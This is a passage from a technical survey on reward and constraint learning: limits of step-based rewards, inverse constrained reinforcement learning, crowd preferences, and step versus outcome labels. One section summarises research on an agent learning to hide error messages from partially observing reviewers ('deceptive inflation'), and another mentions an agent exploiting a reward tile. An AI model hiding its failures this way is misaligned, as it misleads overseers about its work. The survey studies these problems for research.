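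The learner needs at most n proposals, where n is the number of states in the smallest machine that recognises every breach, in any order, as early as possible. The running time grows polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample, but exponentially with k. With five actions, each step has five possible inputs for single episodes, 25 for pairs and 125 for triples.

The guarantee depends heavily on the teacher, who must find the shortest counterexamples and never use more episodes than the rule requires. The learner looks at pairs of episodes only after the teacher has presented one. For rule (5), the learner would first propose that everything is allowed, and a teacher who checks only single episodes would find nothing wrong with that. Finkbeiner and colleagues show how a program can answer the learner's questions when the rule is already written as a logical formula. A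 firm without such a formula needs somebody who thinks of comparing clients by nationality, which is probably the harder part of the teacher's job.

### Sets of policies that no reward picks out

A firm that has decided which policies are acceptable may still want to turn its verdicts into a reward, because standard training algorithms need one. But no step-based reward can pick out the policies that obey rule (5). Abel and colleagues give a small example with the same structure. It has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns this into rule (5).

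A result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* lets us count such cases. A set of policies is the optimal set for some step-based reward exactly when it consists of all the policies that always choose from a fixed list of allowed actions for each state. The actions allowed in one state can't depend on what the policy does in another.

With two states and two actions, there are four deterministic (non-random) policies and 15 non-empty sets of them. Each state has three possible lists (the first action, the second or both), so rewards can pick out 3 × 3 = 9 of the 15 sets. The proportion falls quickly in larger environments. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies and 3,240 possible pairs of acceptable policies. A reward can pick out a pair only if the two policies differ in a single state, as they do in 324 pairs, or 10 per cent. If the acceptable set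 can have any size, rewards can pick out 2,401 of about 2.4 × 10²⁴ sets. These counts assume that every policy can reach every state.

Abel and colleagues also ran experiments to estimate the proportion, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether a reward existed for each set. In nearly all settings, some sets had no such reward. The proportion that had one fell when the sets contained more policies and when those policies differed more from each other.

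The check is practical for a firm that can list its acceptable policies. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the unknown step rewards, where the weights are how often the policy takes each action in each state. A linear program searches for step rewards that give all acceptable policies the same total and a lower total to every other policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. It either finds such rewards or proves that none exist, in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

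The requirement that all acceptable policies score equally well is stricter than most firms need. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser one, under which acceptable policies may score differently as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable policy. In the office with two nationalities, rewards can then pick out 13 of the 15 sets. The two exceptions are rule (5) and its mirror image, which accepts only the discriminating policies. The sum of averages from the proof above shows that no reward can pick out either set.

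### What memory can and can't repair

Some of these failures disappear once the reward can depend on the history. For "always go in the same direction", the agent's state can record the first direction, and the reward can penalize any change. History doesn't help with rule (5), because each episode concerns only one client and even its complete history contains nothing to compare.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain this difference by giving five conditions on a person's preferences that are together necessary and sufficient for a step-based reward to express them. Four come from the classical theory of expected utility and guarantee that each complete history has a score and that the person prefers whichever option has the higher average score. The fifth guarantees that this score is a sum of step rewards, possibly discounted. "Always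 go in the same direction" meets the first four, since we can score a history 1 if the direction never changes and 0 otherwise, but fails the fifth.

Rule (5) already fails one of the first four, called *independence*. If you prefer an apple to a banana, independence says you should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. Suppose half the clients are Brazilian and the firm prefers either fair policy to either discriminating one. By independence, the firm must then prefer tossing a coin before each episode to choose between "always ask" and "never ask" to tossing a coin to choose between "ask only about Brazilians" and "ask only about Germans". But both procedures make all four episodes equally likely, so the firm would have to prefer one distribution of episodes to that same distribution.

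Researchers have proposed many alternatives to step-based rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare 17 ways of stating an objective. They count one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Often two formalisms can't be ranked this way. For example, reward machines and temporal logic can both express the redaction rule, but each can also express objectives that the other can't. Subramani and colleagues find no formalism that is both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current methods. They also point out that many methods for learning rewards from people assume that the reward is step-based.

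Their comparison includes objectives that apply a nonlinear function to average totals, and these can express rule (5). Reward machines and temporal logic can't express it in the office, because they rank policies by averaging a score for each episode, and the proof about average scores applies to any such ranking.

Two limits on averages are also enough for rule (5). Suppose again that half of the clients are Brazilian. Give an episode a score of +1 if the agent asks about a Brazilian client, −1 if it asks about a German one, and 0 if it doesn't ask. The average score is then half the difference between the two approval rates. Requiring the average to be at most 0 and at least 0 picks out exactly the policies that treat the nationalities equally, including those that ask at random. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves more generally that several step-based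 rewards used together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

The scores of +1 and −1 only serve to compare the two rates, though. No reviewer would give them as labels, because it is neither good to ask about a German client nor bad to ask about a Brazilian one. A firm can therefore use this method only if it already knows that it wants to compare these rates.

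### What a ranking of policies reveals about costs

Now suppose that the firm's rule is an ordinary cost on steps, and that people can rank all policies by expected total cost, including policies that act at random. This would take an enormous number of judgements, but the ideal case shows what policy labels can't reveal even then. Skalse and Abate prove that, with endless episodes and discounting, two rewards give the same ranking exactly when one can be turned into the other by a combination of three changes:

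- potential shaping, which moves cost between steps
- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward

The last of these changes is called S′-redistribution, where S′ is the state that follows an action. It can make a rare disaster indistinguishable from a constant nuisance. Suppose the agent can install a software update that wipes the firm's archive one time in 1,000.

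| Cost scheme | Update works | Update wipes the archive | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disaster | 0 | 1,000 | 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 |
| Constant nuisance | 1 | 1 | 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1 = 1 |

Ignoring discounting, a policy's expected cost under both schemes equals the average number of updates it installs per episode. A policy that averages three updates, for example, has an expected cost of 3. Both schemes therefore rank all policies identically. A single episode's score would distinguish the schemes, because an episode in which one update works and nothing else goes wrong has a total cost of 0 under the first scheme and 1 under the second.

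The difference between the two schemes matters if the environment changes. If a new version of the update wipes the archive one time in 100, its expected penalty rises to 10 under the first scheme but stays at 1 under the second. Rankings from the old environment don't show which scheme is right.

Ranking by expected cost also treats a rare disaster as equal to a small harm that is certain to happen, if their average cost is the same. A firm that could tolerate 1,000 small nuisances but would go bankrupt without its archive would not rank them equally. If its managers rank policies by how likely the firm is to survive, a learner that assumes they rank by expected cost will misinterpret the ranking. The managers could state their concern directly with a separate limit on how often the agent may lose the archive, like the limit in rule (4).

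Rankings of policies that act at random can show how much worse one harmful event is than another, which comparisons of episodes can't do when people never make mistakes and no episode contains more than one such event. Suppose the firm wants to know whether losing a backup is twice or ten times as bad as sending an unredacted email. It can ask people to compare a policy that always sends one such email with a policy that loses the backup with probability q. If they find the two equally bad when q is 0.5, losing the backup is twice as bad, and if they do so when q is 0.1, it is ten times as bad. But comparisons of episodes can distinguish the two schemes for the update, which rankings of policies can't.

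A less complete ranking rules out fewer possible costs. Skalse and Abate show that if people only identify the best policies, any costs that make the same actions best are consistent with their labels. Even a full ranking doesn't show where the cut-off for acceptable policies lies, because potential shaping can raise every policy's expected total cost by the same amount, so people have to mark the cut-off separately.

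Skalse and Abate's *STARC metrics* measure how much two rewards differ in the policies they favour. The metrics average each reward over the possible outcomes of an action, remove the effect of potential shaping, rescale both rewards to the same size and measure the distance between them. A distance of 0 means that both rewards rank policies identically. A small distance guarantees that a developer who relies on the wrong reward can't lose much, and a large one guarantees that some choice between policies would go badly wrong. But the metrics are defined for one environment, so the two schemes for the update are at distance 0 as long as the update wipes the archive one time in 1,000.

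### Comparing two policies

People can compare two policies, even though they can't rank all of them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) introduces such comparisons as a separate kind of feedback. In its example, an expert watches recordings of two drivers and says who drives better. The expert judges each driver's general behaviour, whereas a comparison of episodes concerns two particular trips.

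Each such verdict tells the learner one thing about the costs. Suppose the firm updates its agent. The new version sends two more emails per episode than the old one, asks for approval one time fewer, and deletes one more backup per 100 episodes. The managers say that the new version is worse. If they judge by expected cost, their verdict means that

2 × (cost of an email) − (cost of asking) + 0.01 × (cost of a deletion) > 0.

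This is true if emails cost 1 and nothing else matters. It is also true if deletions cost 1 and nothing else matters, or if the firm values being asked, so that asking costs −1. The managers may know exactly what bothers them, but their verdict doesn't reveal it. If they gave many noisy verdicts on the same two versions, the frequency of each answer could reveal the size of the sum, but not which part of it is responsible.

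Several pieces of feedback can still leave it unclear which of two policies a person prefers. Lazzati and Metelli simulated a person, Alice, who assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three kinds of object on a three-lane road. The learner received one piece of feedback from demonstrations, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of episodes. It then had to estimate how much Alice prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true difference in expected reward was 0.39, but the feedback was consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02.

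The Rob-ReL algorithm finds both ends of this range and returns the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. A learner that picks any reward that fits could be wrong by twice as much. Reporting the midpoint with its maximum error lets the firm judge whether the remaining ambiguity is small enough for its decision. Here the ambiguity is clearly too large for a choice between steering right and steering left.

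The firm can find the fault in its new agent by testing fewer changes at a time. Suppose the update changed 16 habits and the firm knows that exactly one of those changes causes the fault. It can build a version with eight of the changes, ask for a verdict, and keep halving the list until it finds the fault, which takes four verdicts. But if the fault is an increase in a rare event, each verdict may require thousands of episodes. At 2,995 episodes per verdict, the search takes 11,980 episodes. By contrast, someone who labels actions can mark the faulty step after looking at one episode in which the agent deletes a backup.

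Halving the list also assumes that each change is good or bad regardless of the others. Suppose the old agent never asked for approval, one change makes it ask about Brazilians, and another makes it ask about Germans. A version with only one of these changes breaks rule (5), but the version with both obeys it. If the firm ends up with an agent that asks only about Brazilians, it can fix this by making the agent ask about everyone or no one. No single step is faulty, because neither asking about Brazilians nor failing to ask about Germans is wrong in itself.

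## Inferring constraints from safe behaviour

Sometimes a firm has no verdicts, only records of work that nobody complained about. Suppose an experienced employee handled the office's correspondence before the agent took over. Her records amount to one policy label, "acceptable", for her whole way of working. They contain no rejected episodes, and approved examples alone can't reveal where a limit lies, as Gold showed. An assumption about her motives can partly make up for the missing rejections. If she wanted to finish quickly but always avoided the quickest method, there was probably a rule against it.

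*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2020) illustrates this with two bridges. An agent gets more reward the sooner it reaches its goal. The lower bridge is on the shortest route, but a lion is sitting there, so the expert takes the upper one. A learner given the reward can infer that the lower bridge is off limits without being told about the lion. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* looks for the constraints given a policy and a reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy given rewards and constraints.

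### From avoided rewards to a ban

The standard method goes back to Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the expert favours episodes with a high reward but doesn't always pick the best one. Without constraints, the probability of an episode with total reward R is proportional to

e^(βR),

where a larger β means a more consistent expert. A constraint reduces the probability of every forbidden episode to 0 and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1. If the forbidden episodes had a total probability of q, and none of the N recorded episodes is among them, the constraint makes the records more likely by a factor of

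1 / (1 − q)^N.

The likeliest constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most tempting behaviour without ruling out anything the expert did.

Suppose the employee sometimes found the disk full. Deleting a backup was the quickest remedy (reward 3), compressing old files was slower (reward 2), and asking a colleague was slowest (reward 1). With β = 1 and no rule, she would have deleted a backup on 67 per cent of those days. If the records cover ten such days and contain no deletion, they are about 57,000 times more likely under a ban on deleting than under no rule.

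Scobee and Sastry build up the constraints one at a time:

1. Calculate how an expert with this reward would behave without constraints.
2. For each state, action or other feature that never occurs in the records, calculate how much of that behaviour a ban on it would remove.
3. Add the ban that removes the most.
4. Repeat with the behaviour that remains, and stop when another ban would hardly improve the match with the records.

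Without the stopping rule, the most likely constraint would always be a ban on everything the expert didn't do. Some versions replace the rule with a penalty for each extra ban, as Liu and colleagues describe. Finding the smallest set of bans that explains the records is intractable, as *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) notes, so these methods add bans greedily.

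The records must also contain no violations. If the employee deleted a backup even once in the same circumstances, the method can't infer the ban, however often she resisted.

Anwar and colleagues extended the method to continuous states, where a learner can't list every possible ban. They train a neural network to estimate whether each state-action pair is allowed. Training alternates between finding a policy that maximises the reward under the current estimates and adjusting the network to allow more of the expert's steps and fewer of the policy's. In one test, an agent was supposed to drive round a track but could earn more by moving back and forth on a single reward tile. After learning from an expert that drove round the track, the agent stopped exploiting the tile.

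This loop needs a simulator or an environment in which the policy can safely misbehave. The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) needs only safe demonstrations. It learns a model of how actions change the state near the recorded episodes, uses the model to generate similar behaviour with a higher reward, and treats that behaviour as examples of what the constraint forbids. In simulated control tasks, it recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from fixed data, and the resulting policies were safer. The method assumes that no permitted behaviour similar to the expert's would have earned a higher reward. If the employee had overlooked a quicker way to compress files, the method would treat that way as forbidden.

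### Forbidden or merely unrewarding

The employee didn't delete backups on days when the disk was half empty either, when deleting one would only have wasted time. Suppose deleting a backup on such a day had a reward of −3 and carrying on with her work had a reward of 2. With β = 1 and no rule, she would have deleted a backup on 0.7 per cent of those days. Ten days without a deletion are therefore unsurprising, and a ban makes them only 7 per cent more likely.

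More records help only if the employee is careless enough. After 1,000 such days, the records are about 800 times more likely with a ban than without one if β is 1, but only 5 per cent more likely if β is 2. An employee who never makes mistakes would leave no evidence either way. The inference depends heavily on β, which the firm would have to know or estimate.

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on simulated agents crossing a nine-by-nine grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. From 100 demonstrations, the method found constraints on states, actions and other features, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents heading for the bottom right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked round an obstacle on the floor, and the researchers estimated the walkers' reward from earlier walks without the obstacle.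 The method detected the obstacle but also inferred bans on three free squares.

In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) state when the method must forbid an action, assuming the expert never makes mistakes. If an action the expert never takes would earn more reward than the expert's policy, it must break the constraint, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. If the action would earn the same or less, the method doesn't forbid it. The learned rule therefore forbids deleting backups when the disk is full but allows it when the disk is half empty. This is harmless while the agent has the same reward as the employee, because the agent then has no reason to delete backups when the disk is half empty. It becomes dangerous if the firm later rewards the agent for keeping disk use low, which gives the agent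 a reason to delete them.

All this requires the learner to know the reward. The employee may have kept the backups because she often used them herself. If having a backup was worth 5 to her, deleting one had a reward of −2 even on a full disk, so the records are no longer evidence of a ban.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows what can still be concluded in that case. It assumes that several experts have different, unknown rewards but obey the same limits on average cost, and that costs are weighted sums of known features. Any mixture of the experts' policies must then be safe. For example, suppose one employee averages one email and five phone calls per episode, and another averages three emails and one call. An agent that averages two emails and three calls is halfway between them, so it obeys every such limit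 that they both obey.

An agent that averages two emails and four calls has no such guarantee. The firm might cap the number of calls plus twice the number of emails at 7. Both employees would be exactly at the limit, and the agent would exceed it with 8. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy that isn't a mixture, some combination of rewards and constraints makes all the experts' behaviour optimal and the policy unsafe, so without further assumptions only the mixtures can be guaranteed safe.

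The guarantee covers only averages, so it doesn't by itself enforce rule (3), the limit of three emails per episode. Choosing one employee at random before each episode and copying that person throughout would enforce it, if both employees obey the rule.

### Several experts with different tasks

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, object that an agent limited to mixtures of past behaviour may do very badly on a new task. They assume that the learner knows the reward for each task and that all the tasks share a constraint, so demonstrations of different tasks help narrow down what that constraint is. For example, a kitchen robot mustn't break plates whether it is making toast or washing up. A proposed constraint that fits the toast-making demonstrations can be ruled out if it would stop an expert from washing up.

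They also ask how many experts it takes to identify a constraint completely. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which makes a limit on average cost a flat boundary between safe and unsafe policies. An expert who would get more reward by crossing the boundary stops exactly on it. As many such experts as there are state-action pairs are enough to determine the boundary, and therefore the costs up to a common scale, provided that each expert takes every action at least sometimes and none behaves like a mixture of the others.

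For example, suppose there is one state, in which the agent can run the clean-up script, compress files or ask a colleague. Running the script has a cost of 4, compressing 2 and asking 0, and the average cost must not exceed 1.

| Expert | Script | Compress | Ask | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for using the script | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.25 × 4 = 1 |
| Rewarded only for compressing | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

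If the learner knows that asking has zero cost, it can work out from the first expert alone that the script's cost is four times the limit. But compressing could have zero cost or be forbidden outright, since this expert had no reason to do it. The second expert's behaviour shows that the cost of compressing is twice the limit.

Two experts are enough here, although there are three state-action pairs. The three percentages must add up to 100, so all possible policies lie in a triangle, and two points determine a straight line across it. The experts don't have to take every action, because we can tell from their known rewards that the limit is restricting them. But the general condition requires 1,000 suitably different experts for an office with 200 states and five actions.

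Kim and colleagues reply that full identification is too strong a goal, because it requires knowing the cost of every action in every state, including states that no sensible policy visits. They prove a weaker guarantee for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. With enough tasks, an agent that obeys the learned constraint will, on average over new tasks, be nearly as safe as the experts and earn nearly as much reward. The required number of tasks grows with the square of the horizon but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. Because the guarantee holds only on average, the agent could still act very unsafely in a rare task where deleting backups increases reward.

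Their algorithm trains one policy per task under the current constraint, picks the constraint that best separates all these policies from all the experts, and repeats. They tested the single-task version on a simulated four-legged "ant" robot with a limit on either its speed or its position. When the candidate constraints were simple linear functions, the method recovered the true limit. When they added noise to the expert's actions, the method no longer recovered the limit exactly, but the learned policy still earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

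Kim and colleagues tested the method in a maze whose walls the ant could walk through for a penalty. From demonstrations of one route, it inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and combining them afterwards also failed. When they trained one constraint on all ten tasks together, it approximately reproduced the maze, and the policies matched the experts in both reward and safety.

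The constraints in these tests all apply to single steps. *ILCL* (2025) infers temporal logic rules from demonstrations. Such rules can also express requirements about the order of steps, such as rule (2), which requires redaction before sending.

### Taking a constraint to a new environment

A developer may want to reuse a learned constraint with a different robot or task. Anwar and colleagues took a constraint learned from the ant, which wasn't allowed to go too far backwards, and transferred it to a simple rolling robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. Both reached expert-level performance. Constraints from two simpler methods also prevented every violation, but they banned so much that the new robots earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint. One of these methods had done just as well as theirs on the original ant, so its excessive bans became visible only after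 the transfer.

Whether a constraint still works in a new environment can also depend on how the learner stores it. Yue and colleagues compare explicit costs with *reward corrections*, which are penalties added to the reward until the expert's behaviour looks optimal. Suppose an unsafe route earns 2 and a safe route earns 1. A correction of −1.1 reduces the unsafe route to 0.9, so the agent takes the safe one. In a new environment where the unsafe route earns 2.1 and the safe one 0.9, the same correction reduces the unsafe route only to 1.0, so the agent takes it. A ban on the unsafe state would have kept the agent on the safe route in both environments.

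The upper bound on the number of samples needed to learn corrections is lower than the bound for explicit costs by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², ignoring other constants, which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Corrections also matched the expert sooner in four small grid environments. But when Yue and colleagues raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15 and made movement less predictable, the corrections led to unsafe policies, while explicit costs led to safe policies that got as much reward as the expert.

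Their guarantee for explicit costs applies to complete bans, and only to actions that break the constraint and would have been rewarding in both environments. It doesn't cover the employee's unrewarding deletions on a half-empty disk. If the constraint is a limit on average cost, the guarantee no longer holds even for the actions it would otherwise cover, because an agent can offset them with lower-cost steps elsewhere.

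A change in how the environment works causes a different problem. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider a driver who never hits a tree. The driver also never enters a state from which a crash is unavoidable, such as heading for a tree too fast to brake. "Don't hit a tree" and "don't enter a state from which you must hit a tree" allow exactly the same policies, so we can't tell them apart by observing safe driving. Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the inference returns the larger set, which contains every state from which failure is inevitable.

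That set depends on the car's brakes. For a car with weaker brakes, the learned constraint would apply too late, and for one with stronger brakes it would be stricter than necessary. Similarly, if a clean-up script always deletes the backup, a learned ban on starting it becomes unnecessary once a new version leaves backups alone.

### When the limits are known but the reward is not

*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) addresses the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraints and infers the reward. When an expert acts right at a limit, their behaviour shows where the limit is but not how much further they wanted to go.

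Suppose an employee can answer emails with a template or by hand, but may use the template for at most 75 per cent of replies. The template has a reward of 2 and writing by hand has a reward of 0. Her choices are noisy, with β = 1, so without the limit she would use the template for 88 per cent of replies. With the limit, she uses it for 75 per cent, as she would if the template's reward were 1.1 or 100. A learner that ignores the limit would infer a reward of 1.1, which produces 75 per cent without any limit. If the firm then lifted the limit, this learner would still predict 75 per cent instead of 88.

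Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove when such a reward can be reused. The theorem assumes that

- some policy obeys the limits with room to spare
- the expert is optimal for at least one candidate reward
- the expert's objective includes a bonus for varied behaviour that makes the best policy unique and ensures that the expert sometimes takes every action.

The rewards that fit the expert's policy all lead to the same behaviour, under every small change in the environment's dynamics and every possible limit, if and only if they differ only by the same constant added to every step. This assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly.

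This condition never holds when the reward is unrestricted and there is more than one state, because potential shaping, which moves reward between steps, always leaves more freedom than a single constant.

Restricting the candidate rewards can solve the problem. Suppose the firm allows only weighted sums of chosen features, such as the time saved and the number of clients answered. The expert's behaviour identifies the reward exactly if no such sum, other than zero, can also be written as a combination of potential shaping and the costs in the constraints. When the dynamics are known, the firm can check this by comparing the ranks of matrices:

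rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ.

The columns of Φ are the features, and those of Ξ are the possible shapings and the constraint costs.

No choice of features can pass this test in the template example. Adding a constant to both rewards and adding a multiple of the template's cost can together produce any pair of rewards, so no dimensions are left for the features. Larger environments leave more room for them. In the office with 1,000 state-action pairs, shaping takes up 200 dimensions and a single constraint normally takes up one more, which leaves at most 799 independent features. The firm has to choose them from what it knows about the employee's aims, because it can't confirm the choice from her behaviour.

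### Shared safety rules in crowd preferences

When many people with different goals compare episodes, what they agree on may reveal an unstated safety rule. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, assume that each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared penalty, K, for every unsafe step. If the personal reward for each step lies between −m and m, the personal totals of two L-step episodes differ by at most 2Lm. If K is above 2Lm, everyone therefore prefers any safe episode to any unsafe one. For 20-step episodes and personal rewards between −1 and 1, a penalty above 40 is enough. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model learned from unlimited comparisons will then also rank every safe episode above every unsafe one.

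The model also learns personal goals. If one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model ranks all episodes exactly as that group does. With ten possible episodes, the share that guarantees this is between 50 and 90 per cent, depending on how far apart the group ranks the episodes that people disagree about. A developer who adds such a model to the reward for a new task may get an agent that is safe but pursues the group's old goal.

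Lin and Brown therefore learn a set of behaviours, called skills, that suit different people in the crowd. For a new task, they train a policy that chooses only among these skills. They tested this in six simulated control environments, where a program generated the labels. In the table, a reward of 1 matches that of a method that knows the true safety penalty, and a cost of 1 matches that of a method that ignores safety.

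| Training method | Average reward | Average safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| True safety penalty known | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| New task's reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Plus a model of crowd preferences, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Plus a model of safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Skills learned through a reward model | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills learned directly from comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |

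Agents that chose among skills were nearly as safe as agents that knew the penalty, with a small loss of reward. The method also worked when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. But the agents did better with comparisons about safety alone, so a firm that can ask people about safety separately probably should.

In a small language-model test, one simulated user supplied 80 per cent of the preferences and another supplied 20 per cent. Training on the task reward alone gave a reward of 0.95 and a harm cost of 0.24, while choosing among skills gave a reward of 0.75 and a harm cost of 0.00. In the control tasks, safety worsened when the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels.

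Agreement among reviewers is imperfect evidence of a safety rule. Lin and Brown acknowledge that the division into shared and personal parts isn't unique. If all of a firm's reviewers happen to dislike informal emails, that preference counts as shared, and an agent limited to the learned skills will avoid them as if they were dangerous. If only the two reviewers who understand backups object to deleting them, the assumption of a shared penalty fails, and some of the learned skills may include deletion.

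Switching between skills can also be unsafe when safety depends on the order of events. One skill may read a client file, redact it and send it, while another may send files without redacting them because it is meant for files that never need redaction. Each skill is safe when followed from start to finish. But Lin and Brown's policy can change skills at every step, so it could read a file with the first skill and send it unredacted with the second, unless the state records that the file still needs redaction.

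## Labelling language-model agents: what people can see and mark

The people who label the agent's work need that information too. If they work from an office log that leaves out redactions, they have to give "read, redact, send" and "read, send" the same label, whether they judge the email or the whole run. Judging whole policies doesn't help, because an agent that always redacts and one that never does produce identical logs. Labellers can tell the two agents apart only with information from outside the log, such as the sent emails.

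### Judging what seems to have happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses comparisons by people who see only part of each episode. The person sees a record of each episode, forms a belief about which episodes could have produced it, and tends to prefer the record with the higher expected score, with noise that follows the Bradley–Terry model.

In one of their examples, an agent can install software and add a command that hides error messages. The log is silent both when the agent skips the installation and when it tries, fails and hides the failure. Suppose a success is worth 6, skipping 0, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5, and half of all attempts succeed. If reviewers who see a silent log assign probability h to a hidden failure, the expected value for them is −5h.

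| Policy | True average score | Average score in reviewers' eyes | The same, with h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −5h | −0.5 |
| Install openly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 3 − 2.5h | 2.75 |

An agent trained on these reviewers' comparisons learns to hide errors unless h is above 0.8. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*.

Reviewers can also be too suspicious. In another example, the log shows nothing after a successful installation, and reviewers suspect that the agent skipped it. The agent learns to print long logs that the reviewers would rather not read, which Lang and colleagues call *overjustification*. They prove that if the best policies don't look best to reviewers, any policy that does look best has at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes that the same states always produce the same record.

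A learner can do better if it knows exactly what reviewers believe when they see each record. Let G be the list of true episode scores and B the table of beliefs, with one row per record and one column per episode. Unlimited comparisons then reveal B·G, the expected score of each record, up to one constant. Some change Δ to the episode scores goes unnoticed if

- B·Δ = 0, so that no record looks better or worse than before
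- some set of rewards on single states would produce Δ as its episode totals.

Lang and colleagues prove that comparisons determine the episode scores, up to a constant, exactly when no Δ other than zero meets both conditions.

The installation example fails this test. A success leaves the same log whether or not the agent used the hiding command. If reviewers think both cases are equally likely, their comparisons determine only the average score of the two kinds of success. The true scores of 6 and 6 fit, but so do −94 for a success without the hiding command and 106 for a success with it. A learner that adopts the second pair will train the agent to hide errors, even though the learner has an exact model of the reviewers' beliefs.

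The second condition can remove such an ambiguity. Suppose the log of a one-file job shows only that the agent removed the file, and reviewers think it equally likely that the agent deleted or archived it. Only the average of the two costs can be recovered from these records. If the logs of two-file jobs show whether the agent deleted both files, comparing runs in which it did with runs in which it did nothing gives twice the cost of a deletion. The cost of archiving then follows from the average, because a deletion has the same cost in both kinds of job.

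Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated reviewer in four versions of their examples. A learner that knew the reviewer's beliefs found the best policy in three of them, while one that ignored the missing information found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the scores were still ambiguous. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred scores.

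Finding out what reviewers believe is probably the harder part. Reviewers don't hold a probability for every possible history of an office computer, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs using a few features, such as whether the agent leaked client data and whether it answered the client. They cite an early experiment in which reviewers watched a video of a simulated robot hand. The reviewers sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they praised the wrong movement. A learner that modeled this mistake could count the praise as evidence that people want the hand to grasp the ball.

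Lang and Forré's condition for recovering the scores is that reviewers' beliefs vary enough, across the records they see, to cover the combinations of features that can occur. For example, if no reviewer suspects a leak in any run, the feedback can't be used to learn how bad a leak would be. They also show that the learner's model of reviewers' beliefs needn't match the real beliefs exactly, provided it is flexible enough to represent them. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

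### Step and outcome labels in mathematics

Hidden information matters less in mathematics, where reviewers can read the whole written solution. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared step and outcome labels on grade-school problems. A program can produce the outcome labels by checking the final answer. For the step labels, people marked the first major mistake, if any, in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 labelled steps. The researchers used the labels to train models that score solutions and help pick one of 96 attempts.

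| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Worked solutions, plus a checker trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions, plus a checker trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers alone produced almost as many right answers as training on worked solutions, but more of them came from faulty reasoning. The choice of labels for the checker made much less difference. The checker trained on final answers agreed with human step labels more often (85 per cent) than with the labels it had learned from (77 per cent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer itself.

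The human raters often disagreed about whether a solution contained a faulty step, even though the material has objectively right answers. When the model trained only on final answers got the answer right, both raters found a faulty step in 7.9 per cent of its solutions and at least one rater did in 31.7 per cent, so they disagreed about almost one solution in four.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used harder problems and about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Labellers usually stopped at a solution's first mistake, like the supervisor who stops the office agent at its first unsafe step. A checker trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 72.9 per cent of 234 recent exam questions, compared with 63.8 per cent for a checker trained on final answers.

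The two checkers had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data, but a large model supplied the labels instead of people. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to the difficulty of tracing errors, since most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere and labelling the whole solution "wrong" adds little information.

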